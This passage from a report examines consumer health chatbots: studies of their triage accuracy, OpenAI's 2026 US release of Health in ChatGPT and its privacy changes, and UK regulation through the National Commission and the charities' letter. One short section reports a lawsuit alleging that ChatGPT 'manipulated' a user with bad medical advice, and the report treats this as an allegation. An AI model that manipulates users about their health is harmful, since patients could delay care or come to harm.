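| Breda and colleagues | 13,917 app users | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Interview against user-led chat | Chatbots' diagnoses |
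| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 clinic patients | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Chatbot against clinicians | Safety, diagnoses and plans |
| Tan and colleagues | 802 app users | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preparation agent against ordinary chatbot | Users' and clinicians' ratings |
| *SIM-UT* | None | ChatGPT, Claude, MedGemma | General against medical models | Chatbots' behaviour over a conversation |
| BMJ Group, on the *BMJ Open* audit | None | Five chatbots in February 2025 | Between chatbots | Chatbots' answers |

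The studies of the newest models didn't involve real users, and the studies that did used Gemini 2.0 or 2.5. None of the studies had a group that worked without a chatbot or checked whether people chose the right level of care. Whether newer chatbots have overcome the problem is therefore untested.

The evidence gives some reason to expect a better result from a chatbot that interviews its users, but less reason to expect one from a newer model in its ordinary form, which still tends to give advice before asking questions. A repeat of the study could test both by giving one group an ordinary 2026 chatbot and another the same model with instructions to ask questions first. If only the second group chose the right action more often, the improvement would be due to the design of the conversation.

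The researchers would also need a new control group instead of reusing the scores from 2024. Search engines now answer many health questions with an AI-written summary above the links, so people who search online may also be reading an LLM's advice. A small difference between the groups might then mean that both had used much the same technology.

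## Wider release in the United States and regulation in Britain, July to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began opening its health features to all logged-in adult ChatGPT users in the United States, both free and paid. It called the new version Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release the product in Britain, where an independent commission proposed new rules for medical AI and 115 health organisations asked the government for safety standards.

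### What changed after the pilot

In the January pilot, OpenAI kept health conversations in a separate space and presented the separation as a safeguard. But more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, because health questions often came up while people were doing something else, such as looking for a recipe. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use linked records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission first, but users can choose to always allow access.

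The table compares what OpenAI announced in January with what it announced in July.

| | January pilot | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | A small group from a waitlist, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | US users aged 18 and over, on the web and iPhones |
| Where ChatGPT could use linked data | Only in the Health space | Any conversation, with permission |
| Memories from health conversations | Stayed in the Health space | Can personalize later chats |
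| Main data sources | US medical records, Apple Health, and apps such as Function and MyFitnessPal | US medical records, One Medical, Function and Apple Health, which can pass on data from other apps |
| Use of conversations to train models | None from the Health space | None that use linked records or Apple Health; others follow the user's usual settings |

The change could help someone who is unsure whether to see a doctor. In Hua and colleagues' simulated conversations about vomiting, the models rarely found out that the patient had diabetes. A linked record would probably have shown it, and ChatGPT can now consult linked records in ordinary chats, where most people ask health questions. This works only if the user has linked the record and allowed access, and if the record is correct. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay listed after someone stops taking it, and lets users correct their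 conditions and medicines.

The new version protects some conversations less than the pilot did. Since July, when a person describes symptoms without using linked data, only their ordinary settings have protected the conversation. In July, OpenAI still promised not to train on conversations that used linked data, whatever the user's settings, but it ended that promise in its November privacy notice.

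Linking ChatGPT to other services creates another risk because it can now act through them, for example by sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data. OpenAI says that extra safeguards check whether the sharing matches what the user asked for, and that ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. Users who disconnect a source can expect OpenAI to delete the synced data within 30 days, but any data already in their chats stays there until they delete the chats.

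### The safety evidence OpenAI offered

In its July announcement, OpenAI claimed progress on the weaknesses found in the Oxford trial and the Mount Sinai test, but mentioned neither study. It said GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had made "meaningful gains" in recognizing when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health.

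The announcement contains no figures for any of these improvements. OpenAI wrote that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its benchmark of difficult health tasks, but did not say by how much. It also did not report how often either model sends people with emergencies to hospital, which would have answered the Mount Sinai team most directly. The nearest independent figure is the 15.7% under-triage rate that Hua and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, though the Instant version may behave differently.

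OpenAI also said that physicians had "extensively tested" the product with linked health data before its release. Such tests can catch dangerous replies and errors in reading lab results. But a physician knows that how quickly a headache comes on matters, and will probably mention it. The Oxford participants often left out details like that. OpenAI would have needed to watch ordinary users make decisions with the product to find out whether it works for them.

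Because the release was gradual, OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT Health fairly cheaply by choosing at random which users got access first, then giving both groups the same written cases and comparing their answers. If OpenAI ran such a comparison, it did not mention it in July.

Most of the company's examples show people comparing a new lab result with old ones, preparing for an appointment, or planning exercise around an injury. None of these involves a person with new symptoms deciding whether to seek care, the situation studied in the Oxford trial. The examples may reasonably reflect what the product does best, but they leave out people who use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

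In September, OpenAI announced a separate set of tools that let healthcare organizations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). If clinicians read the answers, they are more likely to notice a mistake than a patient at home.

### A lawsuit over medical advice

The day after the July release, Hasırcıoğlu (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Health Erişime Açıldı* that OpenAI faced serious lawsuits over health advice. The next day, CBS News published *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) with a video about a man who is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice. The video's title includes the words "it manipulated me".

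The man's account is an allegation, and CBS presents it as one in the video's title. The new version of ChatGPT had been out for only two days, so the advice almost certainly came from an earlier one, and the case provides little evidence about Health in ChatGPT.

Either side in such a case could try to use the Oxford trial. A claimant could point out that GPT-4o advised rest in a dark room when the symptoms were those of a brain haemorrhage. OpenAI could reply that users in the trial often left out important symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion, and that it has since retired the model. Neither argument would settle what happened to this man, because the trial compared groups of people judging invented cases. A court would need to know what he told ChatGPT, what it replied, and whether following the reply harmed him.

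### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In January, OpenAI put off releasing ChatGPT Health in the UK until it had worked through the regulatory requirements. The main regulatory question is whether the product is a medical device. As of 27 October, the latest update on OpenAI's original announcement page was about the US launch, and the page gave no date for a UK release.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 treat software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material are evidence of that intention. For example, a kitchen thermometer is a medical device if its maker sells it for checking fevers, but not just because someone uses it to check a child's temperature.

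Whether software that listens to medical consultations counts as a medical device can depend on its stated purpose. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, recently issued guidance on these tools. Some count as medical devices, but those intended solely to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not. Two companies could therefore use the same language model but face different rules if one offers only a summary and the other also offers a diagnosis.

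It makes sense to start from the maker's purpose. If a product's legal status depended only on how people use it, search engines, encyclopedias and perhaps online forums would all be medical devices, since people use them to look up symptoms. A company also can't test its product for every use a customer might think of.

A company can describe a product's purpose narrowly while knowing that people use it more widely. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, so it can hardly consider this use unexpected. Ordinary ChatGPT is still hard to classify because people also use it for homework, coding and holiday plans. ChatGPT Health is easier to classify because OpenAI built it for health.

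Pye reported in January that the UK would probably regulate ChatGPT Health as a medical device. OpenAI's disclaimer that month about diagnosis and treatment would count against this, but the British definition of a medical device also includes monitoring, and inviting users to ask how their cholesterol is trending comes close to that. In July, OpenAI advertised better recognition of urgent cases and did not repeat the disclaimer, although it still said that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical professionals. The July announcement gives a regulator more reason to regulate the product as a medical device.

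The Oxford trial can't answer this question, because it measured how well people did and not what the chatbots' makers intended. The definition covers a chatbot that its maker sells for triage, however good its advice, and may not cover one that gives terrible advice about chest pain. Evidence like the trial's matters more at the next stage, when a regulator decides how risky a device is and what its maker has to prove.

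Manufacturers can generally sell medical devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, by declaring that they meet the rules, without an outside body checking first. HTN reports that many makers of AI products put them in this class themselves, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. So even if a symptom chatbot counted as a medical device, its maker might be able to sell it without showing anyone how real users fare with it.

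### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA launched the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025, well before the Oxford trial reached a journal, to review these rules and advise on new ones. Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was his deputy. The commission published its report on 10 September 2026.

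The report contains 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of them to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Under it, a company could release a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and would have to show that it works safely in practice before getting fuller authorization. Regulators would keep monitoring the model for as long as it was in use. The Commission also wants a public source of safety information about each device, including adverse incidents, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. According to HTN, these powers would include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

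The Commission's recommendations that matter most for chatbots like ChatGPT concern definition and classification. It wants to update the definition of a medical device to make clear which software counts. It also wants a classification system that deals with self-declared Class I products, some of which may need more oversight before anyone uses them.

One objection to testing chatbots as drug companies test medicines is that AI companies replace their models too often, and continuous monitoring would answer it. ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini when the Mount Sinai team tested it in January, and by July free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. Regulators would have learned little from a single approval in January about the product people were using in the summer. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the Commission's technology working group, said of generative AI in general that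 regulators can't "rely on a single point of approval".

The MHRA could find some dangerous advice in a log of a chatbot's replies, but not cases where a user read the right answer and then ignored it. To find failures like those in the Oxford trial, it would need chatbot makers to ask at least a sample of users what they decided to do.

Other recommendations fit hospitals better than private individuals. The Commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals to share responsibility for safety, partly through contracts that set out who controls which risks. It also wants the health service to give providers tools for judging whether they are ready to use AI. Someone using ChatGPT at home has no such contract and no clinician to check the answer. These measures would be more useful for the planned "GP in your pocket", because the health service would be responsible for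 it.

Neither the MHRA's press release nor HTN's summary mentions consumer chatbots or the Oxford trial, but both condense a long report, so the Commission may still have considered either one. The trial's publication is unlikely to have prompted the Commission's interest in consumer products. Commission members discussed the oversight of AI sold directly to the public on 15 December 2025, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*. The Commission's call for evidence, which drew 761 responses according to Medical Device Network, closed on 2 February 2026, a week before *Nature Medicine* published the trial.

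The trial could still have reached the Commission in other ways. The preprint had been public since April 2025, so anyone answering the call for evidence could have cited it. In March and April 2026, soon after the trial made headlines, 78 members of the public attended workshops for the Commission in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The Health Foundation, which ran the research with the polling firm Ipsos, found that participants' top priority was accuracy and that they saw human oversight as a critical condition. Some participants may have read about the trial, but people could easily want both without having heard of it.

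### What the government accepted

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, less than four weeks after receiving them, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law, and most of the work is still to come. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable:

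- By December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on how makers should manage changes to AI devices after release.
- By spring 2027, the government is to publish a plan with deadlines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.
- In 2027, the MHRA is to consult on which AI products count as medical devices and which risk class they belong in.

The government also promised to explore staged authorization. The MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision.

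The draft guidance on changes will help companies that already know their product is a device. Makers of general chatbots need an answer to the question in the 2027 consultation, which was the Commission's first recommendation. Until the MHRA has consulted and the government has acted on the result, a company can still rely heavily on how it words its product's purpose to stay outside the rules.

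The government asked for rules that protect patients, attract investment and help make the NHS "the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world". Staged authorization could serve all three aims, because it would get products to patients sooner while producing evidence from real use. But it could also put a chatbot in front of the public before anyone has shown that it improves people's decisions. The outcome will depend largely on how closely someone supervises the early users.

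### The charities' open letter

On 2 November, a group of health charities wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for artificial intelligence. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 organisations signed the letter, including Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support, Marie Curie and the British Heart Foundation. They asked the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health system and patient groups to agree minimum safety standards, and to set up monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patients.

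Their request covers more than the Commission's work on devices. An AI search summary that gets a fact about cancer treatment wrong could mislead many people, but the company behind it may not intend it for medical use. A clearer definition of a medical device might therefore still not cover it.

The charities want AI systems in the UK to prioritize the NHS and other accredited British sources. Sophie Randall, the forum's director, said the information people get is often based on American sources and may be irrelevant in Britain. Better sources would help with errors like the American phone number in the Oxford conversations, but would do less about miscommunication between participants and chatbots.

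Two of the charities' other requests relate more closely to the problem in the trial: guidance on high-risk topics for which a chatbot should direct people to trusted information and support, and clear signposting to NHS services and professionals. A short, prominent instruction to call an ambulance is harder to miss than the right diagnosis in a list of three. The charities also want mandatory warnings that AI-generated information may be inaccurate.

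The forum's evidence is mostly about wrong information. In an earlier survey, almost half of the members who responded had seen inaccuracies or misinformation on their subject in Google's AI summaries. The members know their subjects well enough to judge errors, but the survey doesn't measure how often the summaries are wrong. Knut Schroeder, a GP in Bristol, said that he often has to debunk information his patients got from AI, and that some patients delay seeking care for serious symptoms while others arrive overly anxious. Whitty had described the same burden on GPs in March.

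The forum also has an interest in the outcome. It runs the PIF TICK, a quality mark for health information, and the letter's signatories ask for a recognized way to verify sources, building on schemes like this one. The signatories publish much of the information that AI companies would have to favour, and the forum is concerned that fewer people now go on to visit trusted sites and specialist support services. Their concern may still be valid, but a government that adopted the idea would need someone independent to decide which sources qualify.

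### Patient Safety Learning and the conversation with the model

Flashman's article of 30 November for Patient Safety Learning has the clearest connection to the trial in the second half of the year. He calls the conversation between patient and model the "weakest link" in AI health advice and uses the Oxford findings to explain why. The idea came from the charity's October workshops, where people kept saying that patients now ask AI what they used to ask Google. Some patients also use it to write complaints about their care or to criticize their treatment.

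Care.data, the NHS data-sharing programme that Flashman contrasts with chatbots, closed in July 2016 after years of criticism. Many people thought its statutory safeguards and national opt-out were inadequate, and neither applies to consumer chatbots. Patients who link their records to a chatbot, or paste them in, may get better advice because it has more information, but they give up some of that protection.

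He concludes that the public needs teaching in how to use commercial AI tools. The trial supports his view that people need help, since many participants left out important symptoms. It doesn't show that teaching would work, because none of the participants received any. Someone with sudden chest pain may also forget what they learned, or be too frightened to write a careful message. Teaching would also do little about the mistakes the models made on their own.
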